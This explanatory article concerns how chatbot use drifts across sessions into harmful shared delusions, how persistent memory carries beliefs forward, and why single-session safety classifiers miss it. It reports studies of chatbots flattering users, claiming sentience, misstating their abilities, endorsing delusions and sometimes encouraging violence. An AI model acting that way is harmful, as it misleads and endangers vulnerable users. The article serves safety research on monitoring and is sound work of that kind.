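# Detecting slow drift from benign chatbot use into harmful joint narratives across sessions

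## Sessions, memory and safety classifiers

Drift in chatbot use is a gradual change across messages or conversations in which each step is small but the total is large. People mostly use chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini for ordinary things like letters, recipes and code. Sometimes, though, a user and a chatbot build a joint narrative over weeks or months, each adding to a shared account of the world or of themselves. It may involve a secret discovery, a conscious machine or persecution. If they strengthen a false belief until the user holds it firmly, the series of conversations is a delusional spiral. Companies screen chatbot conversations for danger, but most of their systems check one message or one conversation at a time, so they can miss a narrative that develops across many conversations.

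An invented case shows why slow drift is hard to detect. A bookkeeper at a haulage firm asks a chatbot for a spreadsheet formula that matches invoices to payments. Two days later, in a second session, she asks why so many totals end in the same two digits, and the chatbot explains rounding and suggests a check for duplicates. In the third session she asks for advice on sleeping better. In the fourth she asks what else could produce the digits, and the chatbot lists pricing rules, a software fault and deliberate tampering. The fifth session is only about tampering. The chatbot helps her set up a log, and it now keeps a note that she is investigating irregularities at work.

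In the fourth week her manager dismisses the matter. In session six, the chatbot agrees that this must be frustrating and drafts a follow-up email. A few days later she asks how whistleblowers store evidence and gets sound general advice. In session eight, in the eighth week, she adds a column of dates from her own life to the log, and the chatbot fills it in and remarks on how many match. In session nine it helps her write a kind message asking her sister for some distance. In session ten, in week eleven, she asks for a timeline of what the two of them have established, and the chatbot writes a tidy one. By then she is certain that someone has been addressing her through the firm's invoices, and she has stopped going to work.

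It is hard to say which of the ten sessions should have set off an alarm. The eighth is the oddest, but on its own it looks like a woman making a table. Uncovering fraud, sleeping badly and falling out with a sister all happen in ordinary life. The problem lies in the order of the sessions and in how much each one carried over from earlier ones.

### Message, session and user

A monitor can assess a message, a session or a user. A message is one turn from either the user or the chatbot. A session is one whole conversation thread. At the user level, the unit is everything one account has done across all its sessions. A session-level classifier uses only the contents of one session, whereas user-level monitoring combines signals from many sessions of the same user.

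In the bookkeeper's case, every message is calmly worded, and a single session shows only a request and how the chatbot handled it. Only her whole record shows that a question about rounding turned into a conviction. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes the same problem for more acute dangers. One conversation contains faint signs of harmful intent, and a later one contains a related request that can look benign without the earlier context.

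A session ends when the user starts a new chat, which may happen ten times a day or once every few months, so drift can also occur within one very long thread. OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and can weaken as a conversation grows. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026), a review of Claude by an American child-safety organisation, found in testing that the chatbot's caution after signs of distress often failed to carry over into a new chat, even with memory on.

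An account doesn't always correspond to one person. Families share accounts, and some people use a chatbot without signing in. If someone develops half of a story with one company's chatbot and half with another's, neither company has the whole story.

### What chatbots keep between sessions

Persistent memory is information that a chatbot keeps from earlier sessions and uses in later ones. Software around the language model, the program that generates the text, stores text about the user and gives some of it to the model along with the user's new message. The model itself does not change as the user talks to it. Current products store and supply this text in three main ways, and often combine them.

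- **Saved facts** are short separate entries, such as a note that the user is a vegetarian or that she is investigating irregularities at work. The user can dictate them, or the chatbot can write them unprompted.
- **Summaries of past chats** condense many conversations into a running description of the user, which the software revises as new conversations come in.
- **Search over old chats** leaves the conversations as they are and fetches passages from them when they seem relevant or when the user asks.

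ChatGPT's memory started with saved facts. OpenAI announced a test with a small group of users in February 2024, in *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024), launched the feature that April and had extended it to free accounts by September. In April 2025 ChatGPT began to draw on all of a paying user's past conversations, and in June free users got a lighter version. The April 2025 change uses a background process that OpenAI calls "dreaming", which reviews the chat history and writes down what seems worth keeping. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the older saved facts depended on strong cues, such as an instruction to remember a trip, while the background process also picks up details mentioned in passing. Bonifacic reported in *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier* (2026) that a much stronger version arrived on 4 June 2026.

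Google also gave Gemini the ability to recall earlier chats, which its product director Citron (2025) announced in February 2025 in *Reference past chats for more tailored help with Gemini Advanced*. That August, 9to5Google (2025) reported a new setting for the use of past chats, switched on by default. Anthropic added search of past chats to Claude the same month. In the demonstration that BGR described in *Claude AI Can Now Search And Reference Past Conversations*, a user asks what they were working on before a vacation and Claude lists five old conversations. Claude later gained a summary that was rebuilt every 24 hours. Anthropic extended Claude's memory to Cowork, its tool for handing over whole tasks, on 25 August 2026 (TechRepublic, 2026, *Claude Memory Now Follows You Into Cowork*). According to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, Claude then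 began saving topics during conversations instead of summarising them afterwards.

In about two years, the products went from saving notes mostly when a user asked to saving them automatically. A product would very likely save a note about the bookkeeper's investigation in 2026, though it might well not have in 2024. Such a note can carry a belief into the next session.

Users' options for managing such notes vary by product. The table draws on the companies' current guidance: OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context* and Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026).

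| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the user can read | A high-level summary that may omit details; in the older version, a list of saved facts | Every stored topic, as a short text the user can edit | An editable summary, for eligible users |
| What deleting a chat does | A separate saved fact from that chat can remain | Memory entries from that chat remain until the user deletes them | Gemini stops using that chat to personalise replies |
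| Switching memory off | Past chats stay in the history | "Pause" keeps the stored topics unused; "reset" erases them for good | The user can turn Memory off in settings |
| Chats that leave no memory | Temporary chat | Incognito chat | Temporary chat |
| Guidance from | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |

What memory leaves out matters as much as the controls. By default, Claude stores nothing about health, religious belief, politics and similar subjects, though a user can opt in. In the bookkeeper's case, memory would probably include her investigation, which counts as everyday work, but omit her bad sleep, which counts as health, even though it is one of the few signs in the ten sessions that she was not well. Anthropic has good privacy reasons for this default, but a memory meant to make a chatbot more useful is a poor record for spotting drift, and the user can rewrite it at will.

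Users can also move memories from one company's chatbot to another's. Google's *Make the switch* explains how to bring them into Gemini by asking the old chatbot for a summary and pasting it in. A user who imports only the summary transfers the conclusions of a joint narrative without the conversations that led to them.

Safety processing continues when memory is off. OpenAI says it makes limited use of context for safety in rare, high-risk situations, whatever the memory setting. Google keeps temporary chats for 72 hours and uses them for purposes that include protecting its users and the public, with some help from human reviewers.

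### How a safety classifier works

The usual safeguard is a classifier, a program that sorts its input into categories. In a post on user wellbeing, Anthropic describes Claude.ai's suicide and self-harm classifier as a small AI model that scans conversations as they happen.

1. **Input.** The system takes in some text: a message, a reply, or a session so far.
2. **Score.** The model turns the text into a number, often between 0 and 1, for how strongly it resembles the examples of some category, such as self-harm.
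3. **Threshold.** The operator has fixed a cut-off in advance, and a score above it counts as a flag.
4. **Action.** The flag triggers something: a banner, a blocked reply, a review by a person.

A classifier's threshold and the action that a flag triggers depend on each other. On Claude.ai, a flag brings up a banner with helplines, which Anthropic also intends for people who ask how to help someone else in distress and for fiction that centres on suicide. Showing the banner to a novelist by mistake does very little harm, so the company can set a low threshold. A flag has far more serious consequences when OpenAI suspects a plan to hurt other people, because a small team reads the conversation and may ban the account or, if the threat is imminent and serious, refer it to the police. A careful operator would want a higher threshold, or a second check, before that step. OpenAI also admitted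 in 2025 that some content that should have been blocked had got through, usually because the classifier had underestimated its severity, and said it was adjusting the thresholds.

A classifier produces a false positive when it flags a harmless case and a false negative when it misses a harmful one. How much trouble each error causes depends heavily on the base rate, the share of users who have the condition the classifier is meant to detect.

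Suppose, in the invented case, that a classifier for delusional belief scores the bookkeeper's first seven sessions below 0.1, the table of dates at 0.35, the message to her sister at 0.05 and the timeline at 0.4. With a threshold of 0.8, it flags nothing. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 would flag two of the ten sessions, but also many auditors, crime writers and employees with real grievances. Adding up the scores would not work either, because a heavy user with a hundred ordinary sessions at 0.02 each would have a higher total than the bookkeeper. None of her sessions contains anything that a self-harm classifier, the kind the companies describe in most detail, is meant to detect.

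### Why companies began with the single message or session

The reasons seem to be mainly practical, though they have to be inferred from what the companies publish about their products. The easiest to work out is the amount of computing required. In the bookkeeper's case, a monitor that reads each session once reads ten sessions' worth of text, while one that rereads the whole history after every session reads 1 + 2 + … + 10, or 55. After a hundred sessions of equal length, the figures are 100 and 5,050. A company can avoid the rereading by keeping summaries, but it then has to decide beforehand which details will matter. OpenAI found the background process for its memory feature practical for free users only after cutting the computing it needs about fivefold. This is only a hint of what monitoring would require, since memory has a different purpose, but both involve going back over the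 conversations of hundreds of millions of people.

Early systems also checked one message at a time because they had to be fast. A classifier that blocks a bad reply has to finish before the user sees it, which leaves no time to read last month's chats. This is a weak argument against running slower checks as well, because nobody needs to detect within half a second a belief that has hardened over eleven weeks.

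Privacy limits how far back monitoring can go. The retention window, the period for which a provider keeps conversation data available for monitoring, varies greatly. Gemini deletes saved activity after 18 months unless the user picks another period. For products that other firms build on its models, OpenAI keeps abuse-detection logs for up to 30 days by default. These logs can hold prompts, replies and classifier outputs, though approved customers can keep their content out of them. If the bookkeeper had used such a product, OpenAI's logs in week eleven would have held only sessions eight, nine and ten, without the rounding question, the bad sleep or the turn towards tampering.

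Labeling may be the hardest obstacle. Developers train and test a classifier on examples that people have marked as harmful or harmless. A reviewer can mark a threatening message in seconds. To mark the bookkeeper's history, the reviewer would have to read eleven weeks of conversation and find out what happened at the firm, because the log would look much the same if the invoices really were fraudulent. Even short exchanges can be hard to label because, as Anthropic notes, users' intent is often ambiguous. In Anthropic's tests on suicide and self-harm, Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages that showed clear risk, but in only 86% of multi-turn scenarios. These figures measure the chatbot's replies, not a classifier's accuracy. The gap between them also does not measure the effect of length alone, because some of the multi-turn scenarios were ambiguous.

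Companies therefore started with cases where the user's words show the danger. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that its first measures had prioritized acute self-harm over other kinds of distress. As an example of what those measures could miss, it described a user who has not slept for two nights and cheerfully says he is invincible and can drive around the clock, which ChatGPT might treat as play. Even this case should be easier to detect than slow drift, because the user states his belief in a single message.

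## What a harmful joint narrative is and how it develops

News reports usually call these episodes "AI psychosis", which presumes a diagnosis. *Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026) points out that in most published cases, nobody knows what the person was suffering from. Detecting these episodes in chat records requires a definition that someone could check against those records. A joint narrative counts as harmful when it meets four conditions.

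1. Both sides build it. The chatbot contributes something, such as an explanation, a name or a next step, and the user takes it up later.
2. It resists counterevidence. The American diagnostic manual, the DSM-5, makes this the mark of a delusion, according to the review *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)*. In a joint narrative the chatbot may help to explain the evidence away.
3. Its hold on the user's life grows. Many healthy people have odd beliefs. What makes a delusion clinically serious is mostly how much it preoccupies people, how sure they are and how much it distresses them, as Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, note.
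4. It is tied to harm, either to the user or to someone else, and the harm comes from acting on the story or living inside it.

Eugene Torres, an accountant, met all four criteria. He began using a chatbot for office tasks in early 2025 and within weeks believed that he was trapped in a false universe. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) recounts that he took more ketamine and cut off his family on the chatbot's advice. He came to suspect that the chatbot was flattering him, but he kept spiralling.

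None of the conditions requires the story to be false, because a monitor can rarely tell whether it is. The bookkeeper might have lost her sleep and her job even if the invoices really had been fraudulent. The second condition distinguishes her from an honest investigator, who would drop the column of personal dates once someone showed her that the matches were coincidental.

Several more common things resemble a harmful joint narrative but lack at least one of its parts.

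| | What it shares | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy in one reply | The chatbot endorses a weak idea | Any build-up; the user may ignore the reply |
| Emotional reliance | Long hours, less company, distress when the chatbot is unavailable | A claim about the world that evidence could contradict |
| Fiction and role-play | Both sides add to an elaborate unreal story | Belief; the user can step out of the story |
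| Unusual religious or political belief | Strong conviction, friction with family | The chatbot's authorship; other people hold the belief too |
| Illness that predates the chats | A fixed false belief, and harm | The chatbot's contribution; the user arrives with a finished story |

A person who fits one of these rows can later move into a harmful narrative. This includes people with an earlier diagnosis. Someone with a history of psychosis, for example, can build a new story with a chatbot just as anyone else can. The deciding factor is whether the chats added to the story.

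### Four hard cases

A novelist might spend a year on a book about a machine that becomes conscious, using a chatbot to write the machine's lines. Her chat history would contain thousands of messages in which a computer declares that it is alive. She would not meet the second condition, because she rewrites the ending when her editor objects and expects nothing from the machine once she closes the file. By contrast, *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) describes a participant who began by generating fiction and ended up believing that the chatbot was a sentient version of a fictional character. The wording of the messages might barely change when a user starts to believe the fiction.

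An amateur physicist may have a theory of gravity that his chatbot praises and his family is tired of hearing about. The theory may well be wrong, but that is not a symptom. The test is how he responds when a prediction fails or a physicist finds the error. If he repairs or drops the theory, it is a hobby. By contrast, one participant in Moore and colleagues' study took an erroneous explanation of physics from the chatbot, concluded that they could see into the future and decided to notify space agencies. The case of Allan Brooks, who came to believe he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery, is of the same type.

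The convert is harder to classify. He studies a religion with a chatbot's help, joins it, gives up drinking, loses his old friends and brushes off his brother's objections. To his brother, he seems to meet the last three conditions. But he doesn't meet the first, because the doctrine comes from old texts and a living congregation, and the chatbot only helped him read. By contrast, the participant who wrote stories about cosmology with a chatbot developed a new mysticism from them and eventually identified the chatbot with one of its beings. No one outside the chat helped create that doctrine. The definition is weakest in cases like this, because every new religion starts with very few believers, so a monitor would have to rely heavily on evidence of harm.

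Someone who talks to a character on a companion app for two hours a night and calls him her boyfriend, but knows that he is software, is emotionally reliant rather than caught in a harmful joint narrative. That changes if she decides that he is conscious and that the company is holding him prisoner. Beliefs of that kind can be deadly. One of the 19 users in Moore and colleagues' study believed that OpenAI was committing genocide against sentient AIs, wrote of killing its employees and died by suicide while messaging the chatbot. The four conditions do not settle the case in between, such as the belief that "he really loves me", which a person can hold half-seriously for years.

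### What 19 people's chat logs contain

Moore and colleagues gathered their logs through a survey for people who felt a chatbot had harmed them and through the Human Line Project, a support group. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, with a median of 14 messages per conversation and a maximum of 5,067. After reading samples, the team wrote 28 codes, each of which marks one feature of one message, such as a chatbot's claim to have feelings. The codes cover flattery, attachment, delusional content, mental health, and talk of suicide or violence.

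The researchers could not read every message, so they had a Gemini 3 model score each one from 0 to 10 on each relevant code, with the three preceding messages as context. A score of at least 7 counted as a match for most codes, and the cut-off was 9 for codes about harm. They then labelled 560 messages themselves, with three people labelling each message. Gemini agreed with the human majority 77.9% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and has a maximum of 1, was 0.566. A similar measure of agreement among the humans was 0.613, so the model agreed with the humans nearly as well as they agreed with each other, though they often disagreed.

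Gemini's errors tend to be false positives. In the half of the test sample that the team drew at random, Gemini found 49 matches and the human majority found only 25. Many of the published rates are therefore probably too high, though the last column below suggests that they are off by very different amounts.

| Feature of the message | Share of that speaker's messages, averaged over users | Gemini's test matches that people confirmed |
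|---|---|---|
| Chatbot affirms or encourages the user | 65.0% | 15 of 18 |
| Chatbot ascribes grand significance to the user or the chat | 37.5% | 4 of 13 |
| Chatbot misstates its abilities | 36.7% | 5 of 14 |
| Chatbot endorses a delusion | 29.4% | 9 of 12 |
| Chatbot claims or implies sentience | 21.2% | 13 of 14 |
| User treats the chatbot as a person | 18.7% | 10 of 13 |
| User endorses a delusion | 15.5% | 8 of 12 |
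| User expresses romantic interest | 5.8% | 9 of 12 |

The figure for sentience looks solid. The one for grand significance, which makes for the most quotable examples, doesn't.

Two results differ between parts of the paper. The first is how often the chatbot encouraged violence after users voiced violent thoughts, which they did in 82 messages. The share is a third in the introduction and a figure caption, but 17% in the running text. The same caption gives 16.7% as the share in which the chatbot *discouraged* violence, so the figure in the running text is most likely a mistake. The one-third figure is also uncertain, because although people checked all the users' violent messages by hand, the count of encouraging replies relies on Gemini, and in the test people confirmed only 3 of its 10 matches for that code.

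The second is the number of users who expressed romantic interest in the chatbot, which is 19 of 19 in the results but 15 of 19 in the discussion. The gap is probably explained by an appendix table that counts only users with at least five such messages, which 15 participants (78.9%) had. The other four may have sent a few each, but the classifier is wrong about a quarter of the time, so they could have sent none.

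Moore and colleagues also found that conversations continued for more than twice as long after messages expressing romantic interest, from either side, as after other messages. They continued for over 50% longer after chatbot messages that claimed sentience. The regression compares messages at the same relative position in their conversations, such as a third of the way through, so a longer remainder means a longer conversation overall. Romance and claims of sentience therefore tend to appear in longer conversations. This does not show that such messages keep people talking, because the same pattern would appear if attached users talked longer for reasons of their own.

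The participants volunteered because they felt harmed, and the team left out logs without signs of delusion. There is no comparison group, so the study can't show how often chatbots affirm contented users in everyday conversations. It also doesn't measure change over months. Eleven of the logs have dates and span between 346 and 1,006 days, long enough to measure such change, but the analysis pools the messages and tracks time only within a conversation. Five participants supplied just one conversation. About 81% of the chats whose model is known were with GPT-4o, which is now an old model, though *DelusionEval* (2026) found the same behaviours in newer ones.

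### How the loop works

*Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2025) gives the leading psychiatric account of how these narratives develop. *Folie à deux* is an old term for a delusion that two people share and reinforce in each other. The paper describes a feedback loop that starts when a user voices a suspicion. The chatbot tends to validate it, because developers train chatbots partly on human ratings and people rate agreement highly. The reply is fluent and confident, so the user takes it as outside confirmation and states the suspicion more strongly. The chatbot then bases its next reply on text that includes this stronger statement. A user who withdraws from other people also loses contact with those who might have objected.

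To test the idea, Dohnány and colleagues had two copies of GPT-4o-mini talk to each other for ten turns about a worrying event at work. One copy played a user set to be more or less paranoid, and the other played a chatbot with one of six characters. Across 300 conversations, paranoia on each side raised paranoia on the other. Because no human took part, the experiment is evidence of little beyond how the model adapts to paranoid text, and Dohnány and colleagues call many aspects of their proposal speculative. *Rethinking AI Psychosis* also objects to the name. In the classic diagnosis, a psychotic person passes a delusion to a close companion who is not psychotic, and a chatbot cannot be psychotic.

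Mehta and colleagues looked for the loop in real chat logs from 19 people, which overlap heavily with Moore and colleagues' material. They marked whether each message endorsed a delusion, then estimated how strongly earlier delusional messages from each side raised the odds of another. A model that included the chatbot's influence on the user fitted the data much better than one that left it out. Users had a strong effect on the chatbot's next reply, but it halved within half a reply. The chatbot's effect on the user was weaker at first but faded more slowly.

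On average, the strongest effect was the chatbot's on itself. Its earlier delusional messages added 1.09 to the log-odds of another, compared with about 0.4 for its effect on the user and 0.24 for the user's effect on it. Sycophancy alone would not predict this, because a chatbot that only echoed the user would become less delusional when the user did, whereas these chatbots tended to stay consistent with what they had already written. The method shows that earlier messages help predict later ones, but not that they cause them, since a user's bad night could explain a whole run of messages. It also measures only effects that last for a few messages, or at most a stretch of conversation, so it doesn't show what happens over weeks.

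### Why agreement feels like evidence

A small calculation shows how a sensible person could get from near-disbelief to conviction without ever taking a large step. Suppose a man gives his idea one chance in a thousand, which is odds of 1 to 999. Under Bayes' rule, each new piece of evidence multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio: how probable the evidence is if the idea is true, divided by how probable it is if the idea is false. He treats every agreeing reply from a chatbot as very weak evidence, with a ratio of 1.1. After *n* replies his odds are

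1.1ⁿ / 999.

After 36 replies he gives the idea a 3% chance. He passes even odds at the 73rd reply, since 1.1⁷³ is about 1,051, and is 99% sure at the 121st. The median conversation in Moore and colleagues' logs has 14 messages. About seven of those are replies, which is enough to roughly double the odds. He therefore reaches even odds after a little over ten such conversations, without doing anything that looks rash in any of them.

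He is wrong to multiply the factors for all 73 replies, because that is valid only if each reply would be new evidence even to someone who had already seen the others. A chatbot that agrees because he has stated the idea would agree just as readily if the idea were false, so the correct ratio is 1 and the odds should not change. Even if the first reply did draw on something real in the model's training, the next 72 draw on the same thing and add no further evidence. All 73 together are then worth a single factor of 1.1, which should raise the chance he gives the idea from 0.10% to 0.11%.

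*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) argues more generally that if a chatbot picks examples to fit the user's hypothesis, and the user assumes they are a fair sample of the world, each example makes the user more confident without teaching them anything about reality. This can happen even if the user has no bias of their own.

Chandra and colleagues built this error into a model of conversation. A user is unsure about one yes-or-no fact and talks to a chatbot for 100 rounds. In each round she voices an opinion, picked at random in proportion to her current belief. The chatbot then sees two pieces of data, each of which points to the truth with probability 3/5. An impartial chatbot picks one at random and reports it honestly. A sycophantic chatbot gives whichever reply best supports the opinion she has just voiced, whether or not it is true. She updates her belief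 perfectly by Bayes' rule, but assumes the chatbot is impartial. She gives each reply a likelihood ratio of 1.5, so if she starts at even odds, she becomes more than 99% sure of something false once replies supporting the wrong answer outnumber those supporting the right one by 12. Chandra and colleagues call this a catastrophic spiral.

They ran 10,000 conversations at each level of sycophancy. With an impartial chatbot, such spirals almost never happened. They were significantly more common when one reply in ten was sycophantic, and when every reply was sycophantic, half of the conversations ended in a spiral. Whether a conversation spirals depends largely on chance. If the user happens to voice the false opinion early, the chatbot supports it, which makes her more likely to voice it again.

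The model can also be used to test two obvious remedies. The first is to stop the chatbot from inventing facts, which helps, but a chatbot can also flatter with true facts. When the user voices the false opinion, a true fact chosen at random supports her 40% of the time, while a sycophantic chatbot limited to true facts can find at least one that supports her 64% of the time (1 − 0.6²). The second remedy is to warn the user that the chatbot may be sycophantic and let her work out how much. This also lowers the risk, and she can detect heavy flattery, but at sycophancy rates between 10% and 50% spirals were still more common than with an impartial chatbot. With both remedies in place, they were still more common than with an impartial chatbot once a fifth of replies were sycophantic. Chandra and colleagues suspect that selective truth is harder to notice than invention.

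The result shows that a user doesn't have to be stupid or sick to spiral. It is little help in estimating how many real users are at risk, because the simulated user has no source of information except the chatbot. She also starts out giving the false idea even odds of being true, while people consider most outlandish ideas far less likely than that. Chandra and colleagues report that a starting belief closer to the truth lowers all the rates but doesn't change the pattern.

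### A four-week experiment

It would be unethical to try to induce delusions in an experiment, so the nearest randomized evidence concerns milder outcomes. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), a joint project of the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, Fang, Liu and colleagues asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined a mode (text, neutral voice or engaging voice) with a type of conversation (personal, non-personal or free). Before and after the 28 days, they measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and compulsive use.

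The assigned chatbot mode and type of conversation had small effects. Among people who spent the same amount of time with the chatbot, those assigned either voice ended slightly less lonely and less dependent than those assigned text, by at most about a tenth of a point on four- or five-point scales. People assigned personal conversations ended a little lonelier but less dependent than people who could talk about anything. Average loneliness and time spent with other people both fell over the month. Every group used a chatbot, so the season could explain both changes.

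In the most cited result from Fang and colleagues, heavier users ended the month lonelier, more dependent and less sociable, even after adjustment for their starting levels. But the researchers did not assign the amount of use, so people whose month was going badly may have turned to the chatbot more. This could explain the pattern as easily as the chatbot's influence could.

For joint narratives, the study by Fang and colleagues is mainly useful as a comparison of scale. Participants averaged 5.3 minutes of use a day, and the heaviest user averaged just under 28. Each participant and the chatbot together exchanged an average of roughly 11 messages a day, while the largest log in Moore and colleagues' collection averages about 208 a day over 583 days. Fang and colleagues did not measure delusional belief, and if one user in a thousand developed it within a month, their sample of 981 would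 contain about one case.

### Cause or colour

Clinicians agree that chatbots appear in these episodes but disagree about their role. Sceptics think chatbots supply only the content of the delusions, which have long drawn on the technology of their day. In 1919 the psychoanalyst Viktor Tausk described patients who believed that a machine was controlling them, in one case through invisible wires. *Technology-Themed Persecutory and Related Presentations of Delusions in the Digital Age* reviews more recent cases, in which patients felt that social media platforms were reading their thoughts. On this view, someone who fell ill while talking to a chatbot in 2025 would have fallen ill anyway, but with different delusions.

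In individual cases, something other than the chatbot may often have contributed to the delusions. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) lists a 41-year-old man who developed beliefs about AI and persecution after long use at work. He had also had an earlier drug-induced psychosis, was taking hormones and barely slept. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* attributes the psychosis to substance use in its title. Torres had no history of mental illness, but he used ketamine.

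The opposing view starts from the fact that a chatbot, unlike a radio, answers the user. Dupré (2026), in *New Paper Proposes What Really Causes AI Psychosis*, reports on psychiatrists who argue that chatbots extend a false belief through a combination of copying the user's way of speaking, tailoring replies to the person and avoiding contradiction. *Hallucinating with AI* (2025) argues on philosophical grounds that such beliefs can form and grow as the user and chatbot build them together. Most clinical writers take a position between the two views. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, for example, propose that a user's vulnerability and the chatbot's traits act together, but they call this mechanism provisional. Their caution is justified, since *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* found seven articles on AI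 psychosis, of which six were conceptual and one tested chatbots on invented cases.

The disagreement is partly about the word "cause", which can mean that the person would have stayed well without the chatbot, or only that the episode would have been shorter, milder or later. Mehta and colleagues found that the chatbot's messages helped to predict what the user wrote next, which gives some support to the weaker claim. There is hardly any evidence for the stronger claim beyond case histories.

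*Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analyses the largest collection of such histories, 185 reports that affected people, relatives and friends sent to the Human Line Project. Clinicians judged that delusions were present in 55.1% of the reports. Only 32.4% mentioned an earlier psychiatric diagnosis and 5.9% an earlier psychotic disorder, while in 44.9% a new illness seemed to have begun, which at first sight counts against the sceptics.

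This evidence is weaker than it first appears. The form for relatives and friends had no question about earlier diagnoses, and 54.7% of the people who wrote about themselves had a diagnosis. The raters also agreed poorly on whether an illness was new (a kappa of 0.35). Some chatbot users would also have had a first psychotic episode even if they had never used a chatbot.

The timing of the harm also suggests that chatbots help cause these episodes. In the reports that gave a date, the harm mostly began between April and September 2025. In April, OpenAI admitted that an update had made GPT-4o excessively sycophantic, and ChatGPT began to draw on users' past conversations. If chatbots only influenced the content of episodes that would have happened anyway, these changes should not have affected how many occurred. But the concentration of cases in these months could also reflect the rapid growth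 in chatbot use and the survey's timing. It opened in August 2025, when people with recent experiences were the most likely to respond.

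## How persistent memory carries a belief forward

In April 2025 ChatGPT became more sycophantic and also gained a longer memory, so we can't tell from the dates of the reported harms which change mattered more. Experiments can separate the two by keeping the model fixed and changing only what it receives from earlier sessions. Several groups ran such tests in 2026, and one result was that a short note about a user's mistaken belief can sway a model more than the conversation in which the user voiced it.

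### From a remark to a fact

For example, suppose that in the bookkeeper's fifth session, the one about tampering, the chatbot helped her set up the log but also pointed out that rounding would produce the same digits.

1. **Statement.** She writes that someone is altering the totals.
2. **Extraction.** A language model reads the conversation and writes a short note for later use: the user is investigating irregularities at work.
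3. **Loss.** The note leaves out the remark about rounding. The word "irregularities" also turns her suspicion into something that exists.
4. **Retrieval.** In session six she asks for a follow-up email to her manager. The software finds the note, which is about her work, and gives it to the model along with her request.
5. **Answer.** Nothing the model can see casts doubt on the irregularities, so it drafts an email that treats them as established.

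Each step could have gone differently. She might have taken the remark back before the software wrote its note. The note could have recorded rounding as the likelier explanation, or the software could have left the note out when she asked for an email. Even with the note in its context, the model could have asked whether she had ruled out rounding.

### How much a note changes the answer

*Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026) tested how a user's misconception affects a model's later answers when the model receives either the full conversation or only notes from it. For each of 598 test questions on science, medicine and morals, a language model invented a plausible misconception that would lead to a particular wrong answer. Two language models then acted out a short conversation in which a user voiced the misconception to an assistant. The researchers put the original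 question to five models, giving them the whole conversation in some runs and, in others, only the notes that a commercial memory system had extracted from it. They counted how often a model that answered correctly without any history switched to the user's wrong answer. The results for GPT-5.2 were as follows.

| What the model received with the question | Switched, science and medicine | Switched, moral dilemmas |
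|---|---|---|
| The whole earlier conversation | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| Notes from Zep | 3.7% | 18.1% |
| Notes from MemOS | 2.6% | 34.3% |
| Notes from Mem0 | 3.5% | 41.2% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate rose from 1.6% with the conversation to 40.2% with Mem0's notes. The paper's summary reports an increase of up to 40%, which appears to mean percentage points.

The result is easy to overstate because the effect is large in only one of the two columns, the one for moral questions. There, a note about the user's principles looks much like the preferences that memory systems are designed to respect. On questions with textbook answers, notes roughly tripled a very small error. The bookkeeper's belief probably falls in between. It is a factual claim, but no textbook covers her firm's invoices, so the model has little knowledge of its own to weigh against the note.

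In that experiment the memory system always processed the conversation, but personal agents, which carry out tasks for a user, decide for themselves what to write down. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models and two agent programs on 1,600 tasks, made from 100 doubtful claims in 16 versions each. In each task a scripted user put forward a claim over five messages. The researchers then erased the conversation, kept the agent's notes and asked three neutral questions in a new session. In one example, the user insisted that throwing things away is never right for a cluttered room. The agent noted the user's preferred method and later, in a guide for a client, told the client to catalogue every item.

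Later answers relied on the claim in 68.1% of runs in which the agent had saved it and 35.6% of runs in which it hadn't. Models therefore often side with such claims even without memory. The agents chose what to save, so they may have saved claims they would have endorsed anyway. But that doesn't seem to explain most of the gap, which was still 28.4 points when Mao and colleagues compared only runs of the same task.

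Newer models did much better overall. With one of the two agent programs, the failure rate was 70.8% for GPT-5.5 and 15.2% for GPT-6-Sol. In the four model families with successive generations, the previous models relied on the claim in 75.9% of runs with a saved note and 47.3% without one. For the latest models, those rates were 40.8% and 16.8%. The gap between runs with and without a note narrowed only slightly, from 28.6 to 24.0 percentage points. As models get better at resisting a claim in conversation, saved notes account for more of the remaining risk.

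*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports the most alarming figures, and they need the most careful interpretation. It gave 18 models a list of about ten notes on a fictional user, followed by a question that called for a neutral answer. The user's stored beliefs biased the median model's answers in 97% of cases, and those of the best model, GPT-5.2, in 59%. But the researchers had used a search program to find combinations of notes and questions that made models fail, and they counted a case as a failure if any one of three attempts went wrong. The figures show that nearly every model has this weakness, but they don't measure how often it matters in everyday use.

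### What the note leaves out

Bensal and colleagues suspect the extraction step most. In one comparison, the simulated assistant either supported the user's mistaken moral view or argued against it. Arguing reduced later errors from 24.8% to 15.7% with Zep and from 43.7% to 31.0% with MemOS, but only from 43.7% to 42.1% with Mem0, probably because Mem0 builds its notes only from the user's messages. With such a system, a chatbot that explained rounding to the bookkeeper would be hardly less likely to make errors in the next session than one that flattered the bookkeeper.

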